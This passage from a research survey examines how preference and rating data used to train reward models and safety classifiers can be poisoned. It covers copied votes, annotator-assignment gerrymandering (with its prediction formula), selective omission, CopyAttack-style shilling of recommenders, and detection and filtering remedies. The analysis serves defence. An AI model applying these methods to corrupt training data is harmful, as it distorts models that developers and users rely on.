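The good result on changed labels probably doesn't carry over to preferences. An expert can see that a picture of a horse doesn't show a dog, but a vote for herbal tea isn't that kind of mistake. The bad result doesn't carry over directly either, since it depends on barely visible changes to the pictures, and an inspector has even less to find in a copied vote.

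Trusted examples can make detection much easier. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has already verified a handful of images as clean or poisoned. The method flags other images that resemble the poisoned ones. Against attacks on CIFAR-10 that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded under 2% of the training data.

The expert's verdicts are outside information, so this success is consistent with the two-worlds argument. The method works on images because the poisoning leaves traces that the poisoned images share. A developer who had confirmed that certain herbal votes were copies could search for similar votes, but the votes most similar in content would include those of the 50 sincere users. Comparing behaviour, such as when the accounts were active, would be more likely to work.

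The trusted examples also have to be free of poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 images assumed to be clean. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned. A developer who used early votes as a trusted sample could have the same problem if the attack had already begun when those votes were cast.

### What filtering costs sincere minorities

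Fleisig and colleagues measured this harm on two datasets whose collectors had recorded which annotators they considered spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the collectors had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their experiences of the job, and the collectors had marked 40 as spammers. The researchers ranked everyone with MACE, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers.

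On the crowdworker survey, none of the methods ever classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the safety ratings, MACE and Cohen's kappa gave a small improvement, which was greatest when only the lowest 2–4% were removed. Removing more people often took out genuine annotators who disagreed with the others, and it moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion fastest.

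Most spammers gave answers whose distribution looked like everyone else's. The ones who stood out varied their answers less than genuine annotators did, often because they kept giving the same one. If annotators are scored by agreement, someone who always clicks the most popular answer can score well, while a careful person with an unusual opinion scores badly.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, which in the attacked world means at most 59 of the 1,188 accounts. Even if all 59 were copies, 129 of the 188 copies would remain. If the filter can't distinguish the copies from the 50 sincere herbal voters and removes 59 accounts at random from the two groups, it will remove about 12 of the sincere voters. A more aggressive filter would remove even more of them.

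Spammers are only a rough stand-in for amplifiers, because they want to finish quickly and don't try to imitate anyone. Some spammer labels could also be wrong, although the collectors based them on several kinds of evidence. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, mostly because few collectors publish the responses they reject.

Other work suggests that filtering by agreement is common and harms minorities. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a dataset curator who said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. It adds that peer reviewers may take low agreement as a sign of bad data, which gives researchers a reason to remove dissenters even when they want a range of views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which draws on many earlier studies, argues that majority voting typically favours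 a Western, White and male perspective, and that models then perform worse for the groups whose labels it overrides. Both works describe what these filters do when there is no attacker, but neither measures what happens when a developer filters preference data during an attack.

An attacker could also exploit the filter. Suppose a medicine manufacturer wants the chatbot to stop recommending herbal remedies. It could open accounts that copy herbal voters clumsily enough for the developer to notice, and hope that the developer removes everyone who votes that way. This would remove the 50 sincere users along with the copies. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly all research on poisoning language models concerns attackers who insert or replace text, with very little on attacks that work by deletion.

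## Steering a model by choosing whose honest answers it sees

Someone who chooses which annotators judge which answers can steer a model without copying, faking or deleting any votes. Liu and colleagues call this feedback gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to change who wins. In their example, Alice is the stricter judge of health answers and Bob is the stricter judge of political ones. Suppose each calls 70% of answers unsafe on the subject they judge more strictly and 20% on the other. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, the expected number of "unsafe" judgements is 0.4 out of two, but if they swap, it is 1.4. Each annotator contributes one judgement either way, so an audit that only counted contributions would find no difference.

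### How the collector picks the judges

In this study, the collector (whoever assigns the work) must keep the number of items per person and the number of judges per item the same as in an ordinary assignment. Where the design has demographic quotas, the number of judges from each group must also stay the same. The collector makes the assignments before anyone has judged the current items, so they must predict the judgements from past ones.

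The prediction starts with how the whole group would probably judge a new item, based on its past judgements of similar items. It then adjusts for the individual, using the differences between that person's past judgements and what the group's behaviour predicted. These differences are called residuals. For person i and item x, the prediction is

g(x) + Σ κ(x, h) e(i, h) / (1 + Σ κ(x, h))

where g(x) is the group prediction, e(i, h) is the person's residual on past item h, and κ(x, h) measures how similar the two items are, up to a maximum of 1. The sums run over the items that person has judged before. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps the adjustment small when the person has judged little that resembles x.

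A solver then finds the assignment with the highest total prediction, or the lowest if the collector wants to push the model's scores down. The chosen people give their real judgements, and the average for each item becomes the training target for a model that scores new items. That model receives no information about who judged what.

With fixed workloads, the collector can raise the total number of "unsafe" judgements only if annotators are strict about different things. Someone who calls everything unsafe adds the same amount to the total no matter which items they get, and an item that everybody finds unsafe adds the same amount no matter who judges it. If annotators differed only in their general strictness, the collector could give the strict ones all the health items, which would move "unsafe" judgements from other subjects to health but wouldn't increase their number.

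### Results on chatbot safety ratings

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on existing datasets in which the same people had judged many items. They chose which people to assign to each item, then revealed only those people's recorded judgements of it. One dataset, DICES, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. It includes the 350 conversations on which Fleisig and colleagues tested spam filters, but the simulation left out the 19 suspected spammers.

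In the designs based on those 350 conversations, 104 people each judged three of 104 training conversations, and the collector could consult their judgements of 100 other conversations. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the resulting judgements and had it classify new conversations as safe or unsafe. They compared it with models trained on judgements from six assignments that met the same limits but used random priorities instead of past judgements.

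| Design | People | Training conversations | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, first split | 104 | 104 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, second split | 104 | 104 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger release, fewer training items | 144 | 144 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger release, more training items | 144 | 432 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

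The 63-point jump came from a fairly small change in the training data. On the first split, steering raised the number of "unsafe" judgements from about 108 to 137 out of 312, or from 35% to 44%. The model flags a conversation only when its predicted chance of an "unsafe" judgement is above 50%, and the change pushed many conversations past that threshold. The model was unstable even without steering. Of the first two random assignments the researchers tried, one led it to flag no conversations and the other led it to flag 31% of them. The steered model caught about 95% of the conversations that most raters considered unsafe, but it also flagged 66% of those they considered safe.

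Two more splits of the same 350 conversations gave increases of 50 and 37 points over two random assignments, so the large effect wasn't limited to one split. A second language model, Mistral-7B, also moved in the intended direction, by 37 points on the first split and 2.4 on the second.

The smaller effects are less certain. The interval for the second split barely excludes zero, and an interval calculated a different way includes it (p = 0.096). For the design with 432 training conversations, the sign of the result depends on which random assignments are used for comparison. Steering lowered the flag rate by 5.5 points relative to the first two random assignments but raised it by 6.1 points relative to six others. Almost all of that difference came from the random assignments, since the steered model's flag rate hardly changed.

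The researchers also ran models from the two larger-release designs on 4,096 question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, using the original two random assignments for comparison. Steering raised the flag rate by 6.5 points in the design with fewer training items and lowered it by 7.7 points in the other. A collector could therefore change a safety model's behaviour substantially with honest judgements, but couldn't count on the size of the effect or, in some cases, its direction.

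### Results on road videos

Results were steadier on the other dataset, in which 48 people had rated how hazardous they found short road videos. Each simulated participant rated 18 of the 288 training videos, with three people per video, and the researchers trained ConvNeXt, an image model, on the average ratings. Upward steering raised the model's scores for new videos by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 2.4 to 4.9), and downward steering lowered them by 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4). The share of videos scored above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

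Increasing the panel size from three people per video to six helped only a little. The scores still moved up by 3.9 points and down by 2.5.

### What the collector has to know about people

To check that the steering came from knowing individual people, Liu and colleagues replaced each person's history with somebody else's before choosing the assignments. The people assigned still gave their own ratings. On the videos, assignments based on the correct histories moved scores 4.8 points further up and 4.2 points further down than those based on swapped histories.

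Swapping whole histories also changes who appears to give high ratings in general, so the researchers ran a narrower test that kept each person's residuals but shuffled which past videos they belonged to. With intact histories, the upward-steered model scored videos 7.0 points higher than the downward-steered one. Shuffling reduced the gap to −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The collector therefore needs to know what kinds of content each person reacts to.

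Learning this takes a fair amount of data. With 16 past ratings linked to each person, the gap was 2.3 points, and the steering wasn't clearly better than steering with swapped histories. The gap grew to 4.9 points with 64 ratings and 7.0 with all 288. On the first split of the chatbot data, linking 100 past judgements to each person instead of 10 raised the flag rate by 49 points. A labelling firm with long-serving annotators would collect such histories routinely, but a site with mostly anonymous visitors would find it harder.

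### How honest people can produce opposite majorities

Four people are enough to show why assignment has so much power. Suppose they rank three answers about a cold as follows:

- Ann: herbal, medicine, waiting
- Ben: medicine, herbal, waiting
- Cara: waiting, medicine, herbal
- Dev: waiting, herbal, medicine

If all four people compare the herbal answer with the medicine, the vote is tied 2–2. If each person may answer only one question, the collector can ask Ann and Dev to compare herbal with medicine, and herbal wins 2–0. Ben and Cara then compare herbal with waiting and disagree, so that vote is tied. If the collector swaps the two pairs of people, medicine wins 2–0 instead, and herbal against waiting is still tied.

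Liu and colleagues combine groups like this, plus a few extra voters, into a general theorem. For s answers there are d = s(s − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Let L be d/2, rounded up. There is a population of

d(4L + 1)

people, with fixed and sincere rankings, from whom a collector can obtain any pattern of majorities across the pairs. Everyone answers the same number of questions, every pair gets the same number of answers, and the same population works for every pattern and for any workload short of asking everybody everything.

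With three answers, the population is 27 people. If all of them compared every pair, each result would be 15–12. If each person answers one question, nine people judge each pair. By choosing who judges which pair, the collector can make each result either 7–2 in the same direction as the full vote or 6–3 in the opposite direction. The collector can do this separately for each pair, and so could even make herbal beat medicine, medicine beat waiting and waiting beat herbal.

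The theorem depends on specially designed rankings and a population that is close to evenly split. A large majority gives more protection, but only if enough people judge each item. In the example of 1,000 users, 50 prefer the herbal answer. A collector who could identify those 50 could put them all on a panel of 99 and get a herbal majority of 50 to 49. A panel of 100 or more couldn't produce a herbal majority if everyone answered honestly. Panels in preference data usually have at most a few members, so even a very small minority could fill them.

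The theorem also concerns majorities counted from a panel's votes. A trained model may score an item differently from the panel that judged it, because the model also learns from other items.

Liu and colleagues calculated how much a collector who already knew every current judgement in DICES could change the share of "unsafe" judgements. On each split of the 350 conversations, the collector could vary this share by about 99 percentage points, from almost none to almost all, while respecting the workloads and gender quotas. In the larger release, where people had judged only some of the conversations and the quotas were stricter, the range was about 71 points. The prediction method used in the experiments fell far short of these extremes, so a collector with better predictions could probably steer further.

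### What honesty costs the attacker

An attacker who can edit records could reverse some labels. Liu and colleagues compared the fewest labels such an attacker must reverse with the fewest new person–item pairs an honest collector must introduce to reach the same result. They posed 120 such problems on the DICES data. In 29 of them, the honest collector could not reach the result at all, because too few eligible people in the required demographic groups held the necessary opinion. An amplifier is also limited to opinions that somebody holds, but an attacker who reverses labels is not.

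When honest reassignment was possible and some change was needed, it took one to two times as many changes as reversing labels. Changing the majority on a single item always took exactly twice as many, because each person added to a panel displaces someone else, who then needs another item to judge.

In general, the ratio has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues constructed cases in which reversing three labels has the same effect as 3m reassignments among 3m people, for any m of at least 2. With 300 people, that means three reversals or 300 reassignments. Each reassignment leaves another person with the wrong workload, and correcting that takes another reassignment, and so on around the whole group. However, they proved that the ratio never exceeds two for the specially designed schedules behind the 27-person example.

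### Rules that limit the collector

The most successful remedy takes some of the assignments away from the collector. In the video experiment, a public rule that ignored people's judgements chose half of the 864 person–video pairs, and the collector chose the rest. This reduced the gap between the upward- and downward-steered models from 7.0 points to 2.8 (1.7 to 3.9), without any extra ratings. With another image model, ResNet50, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5.

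The gap fell by more than half in both cases. This may be partly because the fixed pairs use up places in people's workloads and on the videos' panels, so the collector can't make some of the most useful matches. The rule has to be outside the collector's control, or the collector could choose a convenient one.

Content quotas had mixed results. The researchers sorted the videos into four groups by visual similarity and fixed how many each person had to rate from each group. They also tried three sets of sham groups, of the same sizes but with mixed content, to separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of having quotas at all. The gap was 5.0 points with the real groups and averaged 6.9 with the sham ones.

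On the chatbot conversations, the same approach didn't help. The gap in the model's scores was slightly larger with real groups than with sham ones on both splits, though neither difference was distinguishable from zero. On the second split, the gap in unsafe flags was 24 percentage points wider with real groups (8 to 39). A quota stops the collector from sending a person more items from one group and fewer from another, but not from choosing which items within a group that person gets. If health and political conversations end up in the same group, the collector can still swap Alice and Bob.

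A developer can also correct the scores after training, using a separate sample of ratings that the collector didn't influence. On the videos, shifting each model's scores so that their mean matched the mean of such a sample removed the difference in mean scores. Some effect on decisions remained, though. Upward steering still raised the share of videos scored above 50 by 5.6 percentage points, and downward steering lowered it by 3.8 points. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well left no clear difference in either direction.

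In the DICES design with 144 training conversations, the same kind of shift almost eliminated the extra unsafe flags, but only because the corrected models flagged almost nothing. The corrected steered model missed 99% of the unsafe conversations. A shift also cannot repair a model's ranking of conversations from safe to unsafe, which steering had made less accurate in that design.

### How this differs from copying

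Unlike an amplifier, the collector adds no records, so the poison rate is zero. Every annotator is a real, separate person, so neither identity checks nor a search for duplicates would find anything.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' result about voting issue by issue helps to explain the difference between copying and gerrymandering. In that result, people's weight on a question depends on how many of its labels they supply. Copying increases one group's total weight, whereas a gerrymandering collector keeps everyone's total weight the same and moves it to the questions where it has the desired effect. Limiting the number of votes per person therefore wouldn't stop the collector, who already gives each person a fixed number.

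The attack leaves evidence in the assignment records, which a developer can demand from a labelling firm. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rules, what information the collector could use, and how much each person contributed. Those records may still be hard to interpret, because a well-run firm might send health conversations to annotators with medical training, who might judge them more strictly than other people.

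*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an attack that exploits the choice of what people label, but its attacker alters pictures so that a model will select them for labelling.

### Leaving out honest answers

A collector who can withhold judgements as well as assign them can use the simpler method of deleting majority votes. In the herbal example, deleting 900 of the 950 votes for the medicine produces a tie, just as adding 900 herbal copies does. For smaller changes, deletion takes more edits than copying. Raising the herbal share from 5% to 20%, for example, takes 750 deletions but only 188 copies.

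Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, tested an attack that only removes true examples. In one experiment, they removed 20 of 400 pictures of two handwritten digits to try to make a classifier misread one particular picture. When the attacker knew the classifier's exact configuration, the attack on a small neural network succeeded every time, with a negligible effect on overall accuracy. Without that knowledge, it succeeded 27% or 45% of the time, depending on how the attacker chose the pictures to remove.

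Filtering for bad examples can't detect this attack, because every remaining example is genuine. But Barash and colleagues point out that someone who knows how large the dataset should be may notice that part of it is missing. Gerrymandering avoids this weakness because the dataset still has the expected number of judgements.

Proof that every record is authentic doesn't help either. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, consider data whose sources have signed each record cryptographically, so that the attacker can't alter or invent any. The attacker can still hide chosen values. One of their methods first decides what false picture the data should give. It then leaves each value visible with a probability proportional to

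(frequency in the false picture) / (true frequency)

The remaining data looks like an honest sample from the false distribution. To make a 5% preference look like 50%, the attacker would keep all 50 herbal votes and about one in 19 of the others, which again leaves 50 of each. The researchers used this approach to hide cause-and-effect relationships from programs that try to infer them from data.

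That example hides 90% of the votes, but smaller omissions can matter when the result is closer. In *Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024), Koyuncu, Gittens and Yener hid less than 20% of the data in real datasets, including one on Californian house prices, and made statistically significant relationships appear insignificant. None of these studies, including the one on handwritten digits, used human preferences or trained a reward model. They show that true records can mislead a learner, but not how many judgements someone would have to withhold from a chatbot's training data.

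### When two votes decide the winner

When two models are nearly tied, omitting far fewer votes can change which one leads, even if nobody is attacking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader on each of several comparison sites. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the full Bradley–Terry ranking to confirm the change.

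Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, even though the former had taken part in more contests than any other model. Changing the rankings in other datasets from the same project took more removals, but still a tiny share of the votes: 28 of 29,845 on image questions, 18 of 10,501 on web design and 61 of 24,469 on search.

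MT-bench, where expert annotators judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that the experts and the questions explain this stability. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry formula, so each one shifts the score a lot. A language model used to review the two votes rated both as untypical of what users would prefer. An outlier filter would remove votes like these, even though the voters may have meant them, so a site's decision to use such a filter could change which model ranks first.

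## Recommender systems attacked with copies of real users

Researchers have copied real people's viewing histories into film recommenders, but no known experiment has copied real annotators' votes into a reward model. The recommender experiments are the closest tests of amplification so far, although recommenders use feedback quite differently from reward models.

### How a recommender infers taste

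Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people have liked. The site keeps a table of ratings, clicks or purchases, with a row for each user and a column for each item (Mao, Wang and colleagues, *IndirectAD*, 2025). A user-based recommender looks for people whose rows are similar to the user's and suggests items they liked that the user hasn't tried. An item-based recommender suggests items similar to the user's past choices, for instance items that the same people tend to like.

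A common version replaces each row and column with a short list of numbers. Its prediction for user u and item i is

r(u, i) = p(u) · q(i)

where p(u) and q(i) are the two lists, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the recorded ratings. People with similar histories end up with similar numbers, so they get similar suggestions.

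An attacker can exploit this by opening accounts that resemble those of the people they want to reach, then giving one item top ratings from those accounts. Researchers call this a shilling attack.

### Why early fake profiles stood out

The first shilling attacks used invented profiles. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) describes two simple kinds. RandomBot rates items at random, and AverageBot draws each rating from a bell curve centred on the item's average. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) reports that most attacks still built profiles from overall statistics of this kind.

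Real users' ratings follow patterns that profiles made of average ratings lack. Someone who loves one slasher film probably likes others, and may dislike musicals. A few hundred profiles built the same way also resemble each other. Detectors therefore search for groups of accounts whose ratings are unusually correlated or suspiciously consistent, according to *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, an interview summary from Data Skeptic.

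Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, take another approach and watch for shifts in the list of numbers that represents each item. In principle this could also catch copied profiles, since they have to shift an item's numbers to work. But real enthusiasm shifts these numbers too, for example when fans reorder their playlists to promote a song.

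### How CopyAttack works

In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) made fake users by copying the histories of real users on another site. They used histories from Flixster to attack a recommender with 19,267 users, trained on data from the film-rating site MovieLens. They then repeated the experiment on a recommender with 38,087 users, using a larger MovieLens dataset and histories from Netflix. They counted only five-star ratings as a sign that someone liked a film.

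The researchers tried to promote 50 films that each had fewer than ten five-star ratings on the target site. Their attacker could add at most 30 profiles. It couldn't see the recommender's code or data, only the lists that the recommender gave to 50 accounts set up in advance.

The method, CopyAttack, has three steps:

1. **Selection.** The attacker sorts the other site's users into a tree of similar groups and rules out everyone whose history lacks the target film. A small neural network at each fork picks a branch, until the path reaches one person.
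2. **Shortening.** Another network decides how much of that person's history to keep, from 10% to 100%, and cuts out a continuous stretch around the target film. If the film is fifth in a history of ten and the network keeps half, films three to seven remain.
3. **Insertion.** The attacker adds the result as a new user. After every three insertions, the attacker checks how many of the 50 accounts now have the film in their top 20. The networks learn from that share which people to copy and how much to cut.

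CopyAttack raised the share of users who had the target film in their top 20 from 3.8% to 26% on the smaller dataset and from 4.6% to 27% on the larger one. An extended version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), added a test on a book site with 6,136 users, using histories from Amazon. It also compared the copied profiles with fake ones generated by an algorithm.

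| Profiles added | Films, from Flixster | Films, from Netflix | Books, from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.6% | 17.8% |
| Real people chosen at random | 3.9% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| Random people who liked the target, whole history | 11.7% | 5.8% | 23.7% |
| The same, cut to 70% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| The same, cut to 40% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Learned selection, whole history | 8.6% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
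| Learned selection and shortening (CopyAttack) | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| Profiles generated by an algorithm | 4.9% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

Real profiles had almost no effect unless they contained the target. On the film sites, even whole histories that contained it were much less effective than CopyAttack, and learned selection didn't help much until the attacker could also shorten the histories. This may be because a history of more than a thousand films connects the target to nearly every other film, which doesn't link it to any particular users.

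In the book data, by contrast, carefully selected whole histories produced most of the gain. CopyAttack's own profiles were hardly shorter than these, at about 11 books each. This is the best evidence in either study that unaltered copies of real users' histories can promote an item.

### How large the effect was

Thirty profiles make up less than 0.2% of the users on either film site, but they would at least quadruple the number of five-star ratings for each target film, since none had more than nine to begin with. A few added judgments have the same effect in preference data when hardly anyone has judged an answer.

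The copies also contained far more feedback than ordinary accounts. Those taken from Flixster averaged 695 films, while the average MovieLens user in that dataset had about 23. If the attacker used all thirty copies, those accounts supplied about 4.5% of the five-star ratings. Limiting the number of ratings per account would have cut that share sharply, but a limit on the number of accounts would have missed the problem.

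The figures of 26% and 27% are somewhat inflated because Fan and colleagues, to save time, ranked each film against only 100 others. A film placed at random would make the top 20 about 20% of the time, so CopyAttack lifted obscure films from well below that level to slightly above it. Against a full catalogue of 7,000 or 8,000 films, many fewer users would have seen them. The top-five rate also rose less, from 2.2% to 4.2% with the Flixster copies and from zero to 8.0% with the Netflix ones.

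### Is a shortened history still real?

A real person gave five stars to every film in a shortened history, and the films stay in their original order. Fan and colleagues chose a continuous stretch of each history partly because they thought a random selection would lose the connection between films watched around the same time. They also thought that keeping only the films most like the target might look less realistic.

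Still, the films that CopyAttack removed were also evidence of the user's taste. The Flixster users it selected had liked well over a thousand films, and it kept roughly half of them. The shortened profile describes someone with narrower interests, for whom the target film matters more. The original user did like that film, but there may be no one with the overall taste the profile shows. A shortened profile is therefore partly fabricated, much like the datasets described earlier in which an attacker hides some of the true records.

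Fan and colleagues argue that copied profiles are hard to detect because they come from real people, and they cite earlier work in which generated profiles stood out. But they didn't run a detector on the copies in their 2020 study. A simple check on profile length might have caught many of them, given the gap between 695 films and 23. It would also have flagged the MovieLens users with the longest profiles, who are probably the most likely to have given an obscure film five stars.

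### Newer attacks and the detectors that miss them

Most newer attacks again use invented histories, but with more carefully chosen surrounding items. Mao and colleagues link the item they want to promote to one that is easier to recommend to the same people. They needed only 1 to 15 fake accounts on datasets of about 6,000 to 32,000 users. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts put a book that had been in nobody's top 20 into the top 20 of 1.1% of the targeted readers. That share is small, but the catalogue held more than 20,000 books.

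Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attacked a newer kind of recommender that uses a small language model to generate the code of the next product a user might want. Synthetic histories made up at most 1% of the training data. On Amazon's industrial products, histories of random items followed by the target, the product being promoted, had almost no effect. When the researchers put a popular product just before the target, the share of users who had looked at that popular product and then saw the target in their top 10 rose by 43 percentage points. Choosing more plausible earlier items increased the gain to 52 points.

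Both groups tested their fakes on the same 2015 detector, which starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the links between users and items. When Zhang and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes, about the same as picking accounts at random. In Mao and colleagues' test it did worse than random, because it tended to rate the fakes as less suspicious than the real users.

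Mao and colleagues then tried a simpler detector, which scores a history by how often its items appear together across the whole dataset. It did better, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.72. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector would still be hard to use in practice because there are so few fakes. Even if it caught half of the ten fake book accounts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the 21,965 real readers, it would flag 5 fakes and about 220 real people.

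Coordination by AI agents seems to make detection harder still. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues ran five detectors on public datasets. The detectors caught most of the fake accounts from earlier attacks but missed most of those run by a coordinated group of AI agents. Agents that aren't trying to hide may be easier to find. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found that popularity influences agents' behaviour more than personal taste does. It suggests that platforms use anomaly detection to identify agents.

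Other attackers start from the accounts of real people. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, alter part of genuine users' histories, which avoids the need for fake accounts. Zhang (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, adds items that fit a user's existing taste. For a MovieLens user who mostly watched films from the 1990s, for example, the target was *Montana*, from 1998. Zhang judges the disguise in that example partly by how well the added films match the user's usual genres. Most of such a history still reflects the user's real choices, except for the entries the attacker changed or added.

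Some defenders now use language models as well. *SemanticShield* (2025) first picks out suspect accounts, then has Llama 3 70B, an open model, read a description of each account's items and rate from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to be genuine. Anyone rated below 3 counts as fake. Like the model judges described earlier, this method could catch nonsense but would probably accept a whole history copied from another site.

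The detector results from 2025 and 2026 all concern invented histories, so they don't show how often a detector would catch copies of real ones. They also come from public datasets. Mao and colleagues say they didn't test their attack against registration costs, bot detection or the other defences of a live platform. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) reports that researchers have run successful shilling experiments on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. But according to Data Skeptic, companies rarely publish data on attacks or on what they catch.

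### What carries over to reward models

Copying random users should fail against preference learning too. If an attacker copies 188 random voters from the herbal example, about 5% of the copies will favour the herbal answer, so that answer's share of the votes will stay at about 5%. An attacker has to know who holds the rare preference, or at least what those people would choose.

The number of copies needed differs between recommenders and reward models, because a recommender serves each user separately and a reward model usually pools everyone's preferences. Suppose a user-based recommender suggests a book on herbal medicine when at least half of the 20 people most similar to a reader liked it, and one of them did. If an attacker adds nine copied fans who resemble the reader more closely than the other 19 do, the recommender will suggest the book, even if the site has many thousands of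 users. Readers with different tastes see no change. In the pooled example, the attacker needed 901 copies to win, but every user who asked about a cold would then get the herbal answer.

Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues' attack reached 1.1% of a group with similar tastes, but only 0.4% of a randomly chosen group. In a reward model, the closest equivalent to a group of similar users is a group of similar prompts. The model can learn one preference for prompts about colds and another for prompts about headaches, but unless it receives information about who is asking, it can't apply a minority's preference only to that minority.

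Shortening the copied history matters less when attacking a reward model. In a recommender, the rest of the history determines whom the copy influences, but in a pooled reward model, a copied person's votes about poetry or tax law barely affect the herbal answer, so the attacker can leave them out. This saves work and gives the developer less behaviour to check. Copying everything would make the account more convincing, but it would also amplify that person's other opinions.

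Votes are also harder to move between chatbots than ratings are between film sites. MovieLens and Flixster had 5,815 films in common, and a five-star rating means much the same on both. Chatbot prompts rarely recur, and different models give different answers, so an attacker would usually have to copy the preference and apply it to new text. Where the same items do appear in two places, copying from elsewhere helps the attacker because the developer can't find the original by looking for duplicates in its own data.

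A film recommender also lists 20 films, while a chatbot normally gives one answer. These studies count an attack as a success even if it only gets a film to nineteenth place, but an answer that the reward model ranks nineteenth will hardly ever reach a user.

Finally, CopyAttack's attacker got quick feedback because the main recommender that Fan and colleagues attacked can take in new users without retraining. A reward model has to be retrained before planted votes have any effect. In their extended study, Fan and colleagues call attacks that depend on retraining infeasible in practice, since an outsider would need to know when the system updates. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to learn by trial and error which people to copy, but a much smaller one if the company retrains its model as often as Cursor does. An attacker who already knows what the minority prefers can keep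 voting until the next update.

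## Coordinated campaigns and real supporters acting together

Political and commercial groups were making opinions look more popular than they are long before anyone trained a chatbot on votes. Social media companies have had to decide which of these campaigns to forbid, and their rules mostly concern who the accounts pretend to be. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) explains the reasoning at Facebook, now Meta. Most of what manipulation campaigns share isn't provably false, and it "would in fact be acceptable political discourse if shared by authentic audiences". The company forbids hiding who runs a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, and evading enforcement.

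Meta calls the most serious form of inauthentic behaviour "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which groups of accounts work together and mislead others about who they are. Under its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. Meta says it applies the rule "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network can break it even if it posts only true statements and sincere opinions.

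Meta treats some other deceptions as less serious. Gleicher explained in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) that these mainly aim to spread content more widely, often for money, and that the line between acceptable and deceptive behaviour isn't always clear. The supplement seller in the herbal example has this kind of motive, although the seller's 200 accounts also use false identities.

An earlier version of the policy, preserved in its change log, banned using inauthentic accounts to mislead people about how popular content is. That describes an amplification attack almost exactly. The current list of banned deceptions includes identity and origin but not popularity, though other Meta rules may still cover fake engagement.

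### Russian accounts on both sides of an argument

In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) studied Twitter accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans. The researchers started with tweets about shootings in 2016 that mentioned Black Lives Matter, Blue Lives Matter or All Lives Matter, and mapped who retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts. Most accounts fell into either a left-leaning or a right-leaning cluster.

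Using a list Twitter had released, they found 29 of the agency's accounts in these clusters, 22 on the left and 7 on the right. Those on the left posed as proud African Americans or as news outlets for racial justice. Those on the right posed as white conservatives, often from the South, or as conservative groups. In both clusters, the agency's accounts repeated views that many of the real users around them already held.

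The accounts blended in well. Arif and colleagues had already published a study of the same conversation when they recognised several accounts on Twitter's list. Two of the agency's accounts were among the ten most retweeted in the left-leaning cluster. The 29 accounts posted 109 tweets in the dataset and received 1,934 retweets, although six were never retweeted.

These figures measure activity, and Arif and colleagues say they cannot assess the accounts' impact. They also warn against reading much into the 22 to 7 split, because Twitter's list was incomplete.

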